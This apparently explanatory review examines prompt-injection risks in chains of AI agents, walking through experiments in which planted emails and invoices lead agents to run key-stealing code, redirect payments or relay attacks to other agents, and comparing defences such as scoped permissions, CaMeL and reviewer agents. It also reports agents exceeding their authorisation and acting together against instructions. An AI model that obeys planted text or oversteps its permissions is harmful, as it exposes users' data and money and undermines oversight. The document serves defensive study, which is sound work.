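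SmarterArticles also cites an October study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of test runs. That is far above the 0.4% that Xu and colleagues measured for single agents, so their result does not show that an agent working alone is generally safe.

Groups of agents have also acted together against instructions during laboratory tests, as Wright notes.

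Collections of real cases mostly cover agents in general. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of harm without an attacker, though Cyera sells products meant to prevent such damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) gathers 44 cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, come closest to counting delegation failures separately. They used a model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 reports of failures in how an agent handled a task. Only 42 (0.6%) described an agent overstepping when it delegated to subagents, compared with 498 that described an agent going beyond the scope of its task. Reddit posts cannot show how common either problem is, and the search missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified in a test sample. Users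 may also blame "the agent" without knowing that a subagent did the damage. The researchers separately surveyed 73 experienced users, who considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice.

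## Is a chain more dangerous than one agent with the same powers?

Experiments have given opposite answers. In one, a team of agents ran harmful code in response to planted emails far more often than a single agent did. In another, a given set of attacks succeeded about half as often against a team as against a single agent. People who call the chain the realistic threat are usually making three claims that need different evidence: that chains are common, that a chain is riskier than one agent with the same powers, and that testing agents one at a time misses risks that appear when they work together.

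The evidence that chains are common is mostly product features and adoption figures, which don't show how many tasks pass between agents. Even if nearly all tasks passed between agents, that would not make a chain more dangerous than a single agent with the same powers.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

As a rule of thumb, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against letting one agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then plant text that instructs the agent to find private data and send it to them. An agent that reads email is exposed to untrusted content because anyone can write to it. Loading an image can be enough to send the data out, as in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot.

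Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it covers actions such as making a payment or deleting a file, as well as leaking data. An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

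Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to collect the user's private mail and forward it. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's ordinary mistakes or a user who confirms a warning without reading it. It also does not replace least privilege, the principle that each program should get only the permissions its task needs.

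### Three agents that each pass

Both rules are written for a single agent. Suppose a household divides the three powers among three agents. A mail agent reads messages from strangers, a files agent reads tax returns and bank statements, and a sending agent can email anyone or make a payment.

| | Reads outside text | Reaches private data | Can send or pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Yes | No | No |
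| Files agent | No | Yes | No |
| Sending agent | No | No | Yes |
| The whole chain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A stranger emails a family, claiming that their accountant has a new address and needs last year's tax return. The mail agent passes this to the files agent as a request. The files agent finds the return and gives it to the sending agent, which emails it to the stranger. Each agent has only one of the three abilities this leak requires: reading mail from strangers, opening private files and sending email. All three agents stay within their permissions, yet together they leak the document.

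Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties can avoid the supervision requirement by starting a new session with a fresh context. A new subagent usually has a fresh context, but the message that starts it may repeat what a stranger wrote. The rule's wording makes this easy to overlook. To keep the rule's protection, a developer would have to treat text from any agent that has read untrusted material as untrusted too.

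Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, turned this idea into a check on a whole team. Let U be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through other agents, and P the set that private data can reach. Let C be the set of agents that can change something or send something out. The team keeps the Rule of Two only if no agent is in all three sets:

U ∩ P ∩ C = ∅

Alhindi applied the check to a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. An email agent reads invoices, and an invoice agent compares them with orders and receipts. An approval agent and a payment agent handle the money. A coordinator assigns the work and maintains the bank's list of payees. Each agent follows the rule on its own, but in the team all except the email agent break it, because a supplier's text can reach them through messages and a shared ledger.

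In a live test, a supplier's email contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in seven. These rates come from one email, one team of agents and an old model, GPT-4o mini. But the check had identified this path before the team ran, and checking each agent separately could not have done so.

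*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden result that neither can reach alone, if the result requires a combination of their capabilities. A minimal example is enough to prove this, but it does not show that a chain is more dangerous than a single agent with the same capabilities. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) describes the same problem inside one agent. A user installs one skill that reads files and another that contacts the network. Each skill alone complies with a policy against combining those powers, but an agent with both violates it.

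*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) notes that software engineers call this problem feature interaction. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a theoretical study of agents in government, concludes that spreading permissions over several agents does not expand what they can reach. But organisations authorise each agent separately, while safety depends on the whole group. The argument from combined powers is therefore good evidence that separate tests miss risks, but it does little to show that a chain is more dangerous than a single agent with the same powers.

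### How good protection fails between agents

In a chain, text written by a stranger can reach the next agent as a request from a fellow agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether protecting each agent separately prevents this.

The researchers used CaMeL to protect an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. This defence divides an agent between two models. One writes a fixed plan from the user's request without seeing any outside text, and the other reads the outside text but cannot choose actions. The researchers asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details over Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

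The orchestrator and the database agent followed the same plans as they would have without the attack. The orchestrator put the summary in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They also prove under mild assumptions that it can happen in any hierarchy of at least two such agents with a source of untrusted data.

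The test did not use CaMeL's optional rules about where data may go, and one of those might have blocked the email. On a larger set of attacks against five models, giving each agent its own CaMeL cut the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the attacks that still succeeded involved boundary laundering. The attacks came from an existing benchmark, so attackers who wrote text to exploit this weakness would probably do better.

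Losing track of who made a request may matter more as models get better at spotting obvious attacks. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested planted text on models including Gemini 3.8 Flash. A standard benchmark attack, which claimed to be an important message from the user, influenced none of them, but they were more willing to follow an instruction that seemed to come from somebody involved in the task, such as a friend asking for a refund to go to their sister. A request relayed by another agent looks more like the friend's message than like the standard attack.

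### Approving steps and dividing responsibility

Approval usually covers one action, but the harm may depend on several. None of the payments in Alhindi's test went to the attacker, because the team had approved each invoice before the coordinator changed the supplier's account details. The next payment to that supplier would use the new account. A person approving it might see a familiar name and a reasonable amount, with no sign that another agent had replaced the account number weeks earlier. A single agent could also spread an attack over two steps, but its history would contain both.

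OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take, so security teams need to verify who the agent is acting for.

Dangerous combinations are harder to notice when different people control the agents. In one part of *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, reviewers assess four components of a system. No component allows a violation on its own, but two of the six pairs do, and so does every group of three. Each dangerous pair includes components approved by different offices, so each office could do its review correctly and still miss the problem.

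When a chain crosses companies, an agent's owner may not know who else is involved. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a server that passes requests to a second server. Text planted at the second server can return through the first, so the client trusts a server it never chose. Willison similarly criticizes MCP for encouraging people to combine tools from different sources. A maker that fixes its own product still cannot protect users from every combination. One agent may use all of those tools, so divided ownership is not unique to chains either.

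### When the subagent is the weak reader

A company that tests only its best model can easily misjudge how safe its chain is. Wang and Mannby (2026) showed this in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, using the ordinary versions of Claude Code and Codex. The agents answered questions about invented facts using a folder of files. One genuine record gave the answer, and one or more forged files contradicted it. A careful reader could spot the forgeries because they had earlier dates than the records they supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line found in every genuine record.

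In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 either read the files itself or delegated the reading to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol could delegate to GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how many of 180 questions each setup got wrong because of the forgery.

| Product and forgery | Lead model alone | Cheaper model alone | Lead with cheaper subagent | Lead with equally strong subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
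| Claude Code, one expert's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged files | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, one expert's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five forged files | 99 | Not tested | 122 | Not tested |

When the folder contained five forged files, a test of Opus alone would have found one error, while the chain made 75. Delegating to a subagent as strong as Opus added almost no errors, and delegating produced none when the folder contained no forgery, so delegation alone did not cause the errors.

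The study's title overstates the result, because the chain made far fewer errors with the five forged files than Haiku did alone. The lead models were not always reliable either. Wang and Mannby report only two errors in 1,080 trials when the lead model read the files itself, but that count excludes forgeries that fooled the model, including the five files that misled Sol on 99 questions.

The experiment also forced the lead model to delegate. In a smaller test, telling it to read the record itself eliminated the errors in all 40 trials. Testing Haiku alone would have revealed its weakness, so the result shows why testing only the lead agent is not enough. Alhindi's payment team and the CaMeL experiment are better evidence that a chain can fail even when every agent passes its own test.

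The number of tests grows quickly when agents are tested in combination. Ten agents need ten individual tests, but they can form 10 × 9 = 90 hand-offs between two agents and 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 sequences of three different agents. A developer can rule out many of these by checking the agents' permissions, as Alhindi's check does. This works if the team is fixed in advance, but not if agents can create new agents while they run.

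An attack may also need testing in parts. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests a system with neither part of a two-part attack, with each part alone and with both together. It judges whether the attack succeeded by what the whole system does, so one agent's refusal is not enough for the system to pass.

### One planted email against one agent and a team

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that a chain can be riskier than a single agent, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. They took one user's mailbox from the Enron collection, a large set of real company emails. They wrote ten questions the user might ask and planted one malicious email for each. Each email was meant to make the system run a Python script that would steal SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

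The single agent ran in a framework called AutoGen and could search and send emails, list contacts and run Python. The team of agents ran in Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator delegates to agents that handle files, write code and run it. The researchers added an agent that could search and send emails and list contacts. They repeated each experiment five times and tried four ways of getting the planted text to the model.

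| How the planted text reached the model | GPT-4o, one agent | GPT-4o, team | GPT-4o mini, one agent | GPT-4o mini, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers put it directly in the context | 2% | 58% | 4% | 54% |
| Email began with the user's question | 2% | 56% | 18% | 56% |
| Email began with ten tokens chosen to match the search | 4% | 72% | 26% | 42% |
| Email began with both | 2% | 80% | 22% | 36% |

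The team ran the script more often in every comparison. The increase was largest for GPT-4o, which almost always refused when working alone. Chang and colleagues suggest that the code-running agent accepted the script because a "trusted" teammate sent it and the agent never saw the planted email or the user's question. They did not test this explanation separately.

The two setups also differed in more than the number of agents. The researchers adapted the planted text for the team, using a template from earlier work on attacking such systems. The two frameworks have different instructions, and the team had extra tools for files and code. Some of the increase may come from a better attack or more capable software. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

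The researchers compared a single agent with a team only for attacks that tried to run code. They tried three other attacks on the single agent alone, and two usually worked. With both additions to the email, GPT-4o sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 98% of runs and GPT-4o mini did so in 84%. When the planted text asked the agent to spread a phishing link through its outgoing emails, GPT-4o complied in 84% of runs and GPT-4o mini in 74%. They also copied the self-spreading instructions in 18% and 64% of runs, respectively. Attempts to dictate the agent's answer worked in only 16% of runs with GPT-4o and 4% with GPT-4o mini.

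Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion less directly. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) reports that attacks on a team's coordination succeeded where older attacks failed against the same models and frameworks. That compares two kinds of attack rather than a team with a single agent. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) measured a 31.2% success rate over 14 routes into a six-agent system, but a rate for one team is of little use here without a matching rate for a single agent.

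### A newer test with the opposite result

*Trident* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, includes a closer comparison. The researchers tested a single GPT-4.1 agent and a GPT-4.1 team on the same tasks and attacks. The team had a coordinator that could only delegate, and specialists for areas such as email and calendars. Each specialist could read everything but make changes only in its own area.

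Without the defence, attacks succeeded in 77.8% of runs against the single agent and 36.7% against the team. When nobody attacked, the team completed 68.9% of tasks and the single agent 80.0%. Under attack, the team completed 45.6% of the user's tasks and the single agent only 13.3%, so the team's resistance was not just a result of getting less done.

The researchers attacked each arrangement in 90 runs, using one style of planted text, and ran the team comparison only once. The gap is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. However, both arrangements faced the same attacks, which may have been better suited to a single agent than to a team. A real attacker who knew about the specialists could adapt the text, as Chang and colleagues did.

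The teams also differed in what the acting agent knew. Each specialist in *Trident* saw the user's original request beside its assigned task, so it could compare a suspicious instruction with what the user had asked for. According to Chang and colleagues, the agent that ran code in their team did not see the user's request. This difference could explain much of the disagreement, but nobody has tested that by changing only this feature in both systems.

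Neither experiment shows that chains are riskier or safer in general. The *Trident* result shows that dividing the work does not always make an attack easier, while the Enron experiment shows that a single agent's caution may not carry over to a team. Design also mattered in Xu and colleagues' tests without an attacker, where hierarchies of supervisors did much worse than networks of equal agents.

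### Why the single agent may be the bigger problem

Attacks on real products suggest that the threat doesn't depend on a chain. By June 2025, Willison had listed attacks on 17 products and features, from ChatGPT to Slack, and one agent with the trifecta is enough for that kind of attack. Most of the later cases described above also needed only one agent. The email assistant in Meta's example has all three dangerous properties by itself, because it reads strangers' messages, can see the user's private mail and can send replies.

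Sometimes an attack uses a second agent but doesn't need it. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding product. A poisoned web page made the main agent collect credentials and code, then use a browser subagent to send them to a malicious site. An ordinary browser tool could presumably have sent them instead. These cases are good evidence that companies should secure single agents first, but weaker evidence about whether chains are more dangerous, because researchers could only attack existing products, many of which had one agent.

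Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts can also contain an attack. If the mail agent cannot make payments, a stranger who misleads it still has to influence another agent. This may partly explain why the specialists in *Trident* did better than the single agent. But the separation has to limit what passes between the agents. Alhindi's payment team already separated mailbox access from bank access, and the planted note still reached the coordinator in more than half the runs.

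Each additional agent is another chance for an attack to fail, as when Claude models left planted text out of their summaries. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), one agent in a group chat revealed a secret, but the other two did not repeat it. Repeating a prompt can overcome a refusal, however. In the same study, a prompt that failed in all five trials on a system using A2A succeeded in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times.

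An extra agent also needs the information to recognise a problem. In a simulated chain, Wang and Mannby had a worker agent report to a second agent that could not see the original source. When an attacker had fooled the worker, the second agent repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases, even with strong models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. When the researchers gave it the source, it made no errors. A reviewer that sees only the previous agent's report may therefore provide very little protection.

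The best argument for chains is that the alternative may be one agent with every permission. Alhindi tested this indirectly with a single GPT-4o mini agent on simulated banking and workplace-chat tasks. Attacks succeeded in 48% of cases when the agent could use every function and in 7% when it could use only those its task required. The 7% is a best case, because Alhindi took the permissions from the benchmark's own solutions, which show exactly what each task needs. A company has good reason to divide one powerful agent into several narrow ones if it can control what passes between them.

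In practice, a chain may replace a less powerful agent rather than an equally powerful one. A manager who would never give bank access to an agent that reads strangers' email might still let that agent send requests to a payment agent, because each agent looks acceptable on its own. The chain could be safer than a single agent with every permission and still be more dangerous than the original email agent, which could not pay anyone.

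## Which safeguards work across a whole chain?

A safeguard for a chain has to keep working after a stranger has misled one of the agents. Suppose the email agent believes the false $480 invoice described earlier, which contains a new account number and a planted claim that the user has confirmed the change. If the email agent then asks the payment agent to pay the new account, some safeguards would still stop the payment, while others would only limit the loss or help somebody trace the money later.

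### Permissions that can only shrink

In a chain, least privilege also means that a child agent should have no permission its parent lacks:

child's permissions ⊆ parent's permissions ∩ permissions the task needs

The child can therefore do only what appears in both sets on the right. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) tested a version of this rule on coding agents with a system called CapScope. Before any agent opens a file, a model reads the user's request and the project's file names, and predicts which files and commands the whole job will need. Ordinary software turns that prediction into a fixed limit on permissions. When the orchestrator starts a subagent, it requests permissions for the subagent, and the software drops any that exceed the limit. The software then checks every tool call against the agent's list of permissions, which it keeps outside the model's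 context so that planted text cannot change it.

In the test, an orchestrator had to repair a small Python program with help from three subagents. One ran the tests, one edited the code and one checked the repair. The planted text asked for an action that looked routine but was unnecessary for the repair, such as writing to a project file. The researchers ran the same team, on the model Qwen3.5 Flash, 75 times under each of four arrangements.

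| Permissions | Attack succeeded | Repair completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One standard list of banned actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task and shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

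The list of banned actions barely helped, because the attacker's request was not on it. The shared policy had to allow code edits, so the test runner could make them too. Under CapScope, agents were not much harder to fool and still tried to carry out the planted instruction in 34 runs, but the misled agent usually lacked the permission it needed. Runs took more than twice as long on average, partly because agents kept retrying after a refusal. Two repairs failed because the ceiling did not include permission to edit the faulty code.

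In the invoice example, the user's request to pay household bills might set a ceiling that covers reading mail and paying saved payees. The payment agent could not add a payee, even if the email agent told it that the user had confirmed the change. It could still pay the engineer twice for the same job, because the second payment would also be within its permissions.

Applied strictly, the rule lets agents pass on only permissions they hold, so an email agent that starts a payment agent must be able to make payments itself. CapScope avoids this by separating what the main orchestrator may do from what it may grant, so an orchestrator that can only read files can still start a subagent that edits them. However, an attacker who misleads the orchestrator can make it give a subagent any permission up to the ceiling on what it may grant. The three successful attacks may have worked this way, since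 all of them started in an instruction file that the orchestrator normally reads.

### Leaks to places the agent may write to

Permissions can also limit where information goes. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes grants that list the holder, the purpose, the kinds of data covered, the permitted actions and destinations, and how many more times the holder may delegate. When an agent delegates, it can remove items from its grant but never add any. In the paper's calendar test, a scheduling agent could send the attendee list only to the company's internal calendar.

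One open-weight model tried to do what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 attacked runs and another in 44 of 45, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. This mostly confirms that the software enforces its own rules, because the attacks aimed at actions the agents had no permission to take. DelegateGuard did less well in a separate set of 90 runs with longer conversations, where leaks fell from 84% of runs to 20% and every task was completed.

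Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that no system of this kind can stop every leak. If an agent may write to a place that an outsider can see, and the software ignores what the agent writes and how much, planted text can cause private information to leak there. For example, many bank transfers include a reference line that the payee can read, so an attacker who was already a saved payee could try to get the payment agent to put private details in it. Preventing such leaks requires inspecting the content as well as the permission.

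The starting grant matters just as much, because DelegateGuard can't correct one that is too broad. It relies on trusted software to turn the user's task into that grant.

### Tokens that record the chain

Inside one product, a single program can store all the permissions. When the email agent and the payment agent come from different companies, the request has to include the permission, usually as a token, a digital credential that one program sends to another.

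Okta, which sells identity software, describes two ways to narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another. The established way uses OAuth, the standard that lets people give one app access to their account in another. Under an extension called token exchange, an agent trades the token from the user's session for a short-lived one with narrower permissions. The other way uses newer tokens, such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which an agent can narrow without contacting the issuer. Each agent adds a signed restriction that later holders cannot remove, so the token also records who delegated to whom. Okta notes that no major identity provider supports these formats natively.

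In the invoice example, the user might issue a token for household bills up to $500. The email agent would restrict it to one payment of $480 and pass it to the payment agent, whose software could check the whole sequence before paying.

The check would also pass for the false invoice. If the user's token allows payments to anybody, the email agent can validly narrow it to the stranger's account. Every signature is genuine and every step reduces the permissions. The token proves that the user authorised the email agent and that the email agent authorised this payment, but the email agent took the account number from a stranger. If the user had limited the token to saved payees at the start, the payment would fail. A payment mandate also proves authorisation and enforces the user's limits, but it doesn't prevent a fraudulent payment that falls within them.

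Narrowing permissions at each step also limits only the agent being called, not the agent that calls it. Okta describes a demonstration by Unit 42 in which a financial assistant asked a malicious research agent for market news. The research agent hid an instruction in its reply that led the assistant to buy ten shares, and the user saw only the news summary. In Okta's account, the assistant made the purchase with a permission it was supposed to have, so one remedy Okta proposes, a narrower token for the research agent, would not have prevented it. That token would only stop the research agent from buying shares itself. Okta also recommends asking the user to confirm through a channel the agents cannot reach, which would have had a better chance of preventing the purchase.

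### Ending a permission when the job ends

Agents often keep permissions after they stop needing them. *Lingering Authority* (2026) presents PORTICO, a system that withdraws some of a coding agent's permissions when the reason for them ends. The agent then no longer sees those permissions among its tools, and any later attempt to use them fails. A payment agent built this way would lose its permission to pay the engineer's bill as soon as the bank returned a transaction reference. If the email agent lost the report and sent the request again, the second payment would fail.

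Permissions can be set to expire at a fixed time, but they also need to be revocable in case something changes unexpectedly. In DelegateGuard, revoking one grant revokes every grant that descends from it, and the software checks the whole line of grants before each action. This would help with the cancelled payment described earlier, in which the user cancels at 9:05 but the payment agent has scheduled the transfer for noon. At noon, the software would detect that the user had withdrawn the original permission and block the transfer, even if nobody had told the payment agent.

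Withdrawing the payment agent's permission stops a transfer only if the agent's own software is still holding it. If the agent has already instructed the bank to pay at noon, withdrawing permission does not cancel that instruction. The user also has to notice that something is wrong, and the receipt for a fraudulent payment looks ordinary.

### Limiting what a new agent inherits

Cai and colleagues propose three remedies for the weaknesses they found in OpenClaw and similar frameworks.

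Their registry records what each subagent may do when it starts. The permissions come from its role, cannot exceed the parent's and never change afterwards. Software checks the registry before each tool call. This check would have blocked the subagent that ran a disguised program, because its role did not include running programs. The registry also lists which agents a subagent may stop. If the Bitcoin reporter tried to stop the Bitcoin tracker, the request would go to their shared parent for approval.

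An OpenClaw subagent can receive a full copy of its parent's memory. With role-limited memory, the framework instead divides that memory into labelled segments and gives the subagent only those its role permits. The subagent that told history jokes would then never have received the rule about the word "popcorn".

The last remedy is a permanent log of changes and withdrawals that parent and child can both read. In the earlier timeline, the email agent starts a bill-paying subagent at 9:00 and the user finds the false invoice at 9:05. The email agent would then record in the log that the invoice is no longer valid. The subagent would check the log before using any item from its memory, and would see that the invoice had been withdrawn. The log would not prevent a payment made before the withdrawal, such as one at 9:04.

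Cai and colleagues argue for these remedies from the design and report no measured test of them. The registry looks the most dependable, because ordinary software makes the decision. Role-limited memory depends on correct labels, which Cai and colleagues leave to future work. It is also a poor defence against the false invoice, because a subagent that pays bills needs to see them, and any sensible labelling would give it the stranger's invoice along with the genuine ones.

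Even with the log, if the subagent's model has to interpret the warning, it may misjudge or ignore it. Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the framework itself rejects any action based on withdrawn information. To do this, the framework would have to track which information each action was based on.

### A planner that never reads the invoice

CaMeL, the 2025 defence that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for chains, builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent between a model that plans and a model that reads. The planning model writes a short program, based only on the user's request, that fixes which tools to use and in what order. As the program runs, other software records where each value came from and checks the values against security rules before every tool call.

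Suppose the user asks a CaMeL agent to pay the heating bill. The planner writes a program that reads the invoice, has the reading model find the amount, looks up the engineer in the saved payees, and makes the payment. The planted line cannot add a step because the planner never receives it.

Suppose the user says "pay this bill using the details on it". The program has to take the account number from the invoice, and the stranger chose that number. The money goes to the wrong account even though the program's steps haven't changed. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an attack of this kind, in which a document directed a payment, succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation but was treated as outside the threats that CaMeL addresses. A rule that payee details must come from the saved list would stop this attack, but it would also stop the user from paying a new tradesperson unless there was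 another way to confirm the account.

CaMeL's security depends heavily on these rules. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL with the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. In two other runs, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

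Estimates of how many tasks agents can complete with CaMeL vary widely. Most come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work, with planted instructions in some of the material. Cai and colleagues cite CaMeL as solving 67% of the tasks with provable security. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. *AgentSys* (2026) also measured a completion rate of about 30% with GPT-4o mini, less than half the rate without a defence. Both papers promote competing systems, and *AgentSys* used a small model that may be bad at writing the programs CaMeL needs. Together, the results suggest that CaMeL's protection is strong and that its usefulness depends heavily on the planning model.

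AgentDojo also has a flaw that lowers the number of tasks agents can complete under attack, whatever the defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the planted text sometimes replaces information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill it has to pay, which makes the task impossible.

Later work suggests that this kind of protection does not depend on CaMeL's particular design. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which enforces similar rules without dividing the agent into a planner and a reader. TACIT completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, and one attack on it was counted as successful. That success is doubtful because the agent booked the hotel the user wanted and only quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel.

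### Keeping the origin attached between agents

Giving each agent its own CaMeL does not prevent boundary laundering, in which outside text reaches the next agent's planner as part of a request. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which divides each hand-off into two channels. One contains the instruction, which the parent's planner wrote without seeing outside text, and the other contains outside values with a record of their origin. The receiving agent's planner reads only the instruction, but it can write a program that uses the values.

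The email agent's hand-off would then contain the instruction "pay this invoice from the saved payee list" and, in a second channel, an amount and an account number marked as coming from a stranger's email. The planted claim that the user had confirmed the account would also be in the second channel, where it could not be mistaken for a message from the user.

In tests on five models, multi-CaMeL stopped the few attacks that still succeeded when each agent had its own CaMeL. It completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest with the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues again left the security rules off, so the result covers attacks that change what an agent does, but not those that change only a value such as an account number. To stop the false invoice, the payment agent would still need a rule against paying an account whose number came from outside.

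Both agents also have to support the two channels, which is feasible within one company's product. If the agents come from different companies, the payment agent would have to rely on the email agent's software to mark outside values correctly.

Tracking where data came from gets harder as a chain gets longer. A model mixes everything in its context, so a cautious system labels the whole output with every source the model read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that every piece of data soon carries every label. If the payment agent's software refuses anything with an outside label, it would then refuse every bill. The paper suggests labels that estimate how much each source contributed, which would be more useful but less certain.

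Outside text can also influence an agent when none of its wording is passed to the next agent. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of influence: copied content, effects on a model's decisions, and information that an agent stores and reuses later. If an invoice includes a threat to cut off the heating, the email agent might decide to pay today instead of waiting for the user. The amount and payee would be correct, and a system that tracked only copied text would find nothing wrong. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, checks for all three kinds of influence, but only by examining records after the agents have finished.

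### Filters between agents

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* also tested four defences on its six-agent team, which analysed financial documents. The defences were signed messages with a record of earlier contributors, filters at every agent's boundary, tools limited by role, and a monitor for unusual message patterns. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Attacks typed by a user | Text planted in tool results | Attacks in messages between agents | Attacks on the orchestrator |
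|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The study reports that the full set of safeguards reduced attack success from 31.2% to 4.2% overall. Applying its averaging method to the rates in the bottom row gives about 3.2%, so the 4.2% figure is a little uncertain, but the reduction is large either way.

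The result for signed messages is harder to accept. In the invoice example, the email agent sent the request itself, so its signature would be valid. Signing should stop an outsider who forges a message from the email agent, but not an email agent that repeats a stranger's claim. The record of earlier contributors might help if it showed that the account number came from an invoice and the payment software used that information. It is also odd that filtering every message did not reduce attacks carried in messages between agents.

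The test used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all old by late 2026. For each type of attack, the study reports the highest success rate among the three models, so the figures overstate how often an attack would work on a typical model. The researchers adjusted the attacks to beat the agents' written instructions but not the new defences. They warn that attackers who adapt to the defences could do better, and cite a review in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

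Filters also stop legitimate work. This one wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. The study's typical job involved 15 messages between agents, so if the filter checked each message once and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a job would be

1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁵ ≈ 0.29

A household could tolerate an occasional question about a bill, but a company whose agents stopped on nearly three jobs in ten would probably make the filter less strict.

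### A separate agent that reviews actions

A reviewer can check the action an agent is about to take instead of the messages that led to it. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before dots act, alongside the owner's Custom Rules. The most detailed figures on this approach come from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that approves or refuses actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. The reviewer considers what the user asked for, the company's security policy and the likely effect of the action. When it refuses, it explains why, and Codex finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time.

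In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, Codex takes 10,000 actions and 720 of them need review. The reviewer approves 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asks the user about the other three. Without the reviewer, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

On artificial test cases, the reviewer refused 99.3% of planted instructions that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included instructions to delete or alter data, although the researchers thought many of the missed cases were not serious. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of cases in which the agent went too far with no attacker involved. People trying to break the system found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues say it should not count as a security guarantee.

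The reviewer helps with a chain because it does not depend on the last agent's good judgment, but it needs the right information. In Wang and Mannby's experiment, a second agent repeated the first agent's error almost every time when it saw only that agent's report. A reviewer for the false invoice should see the user's own instructions and the engineer's saved account number. If it saw only the email agent's claim that the user had confirmed the change, it would probably approve.

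An action also has to reach the reviewer. Codex's reviewer examines only actions that cross the sandbox boundary. A payment agent already has permission to pay, so a similar design might treat every payment as routine and never send one for review. For payments, a feature of the transaction should trigger the review, such as a payee the user has never paid before.

*Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* describes how OpenAI combines the reviewer with sandboxes, a separate identity for each agent, and monitoring.

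### What a person should approve

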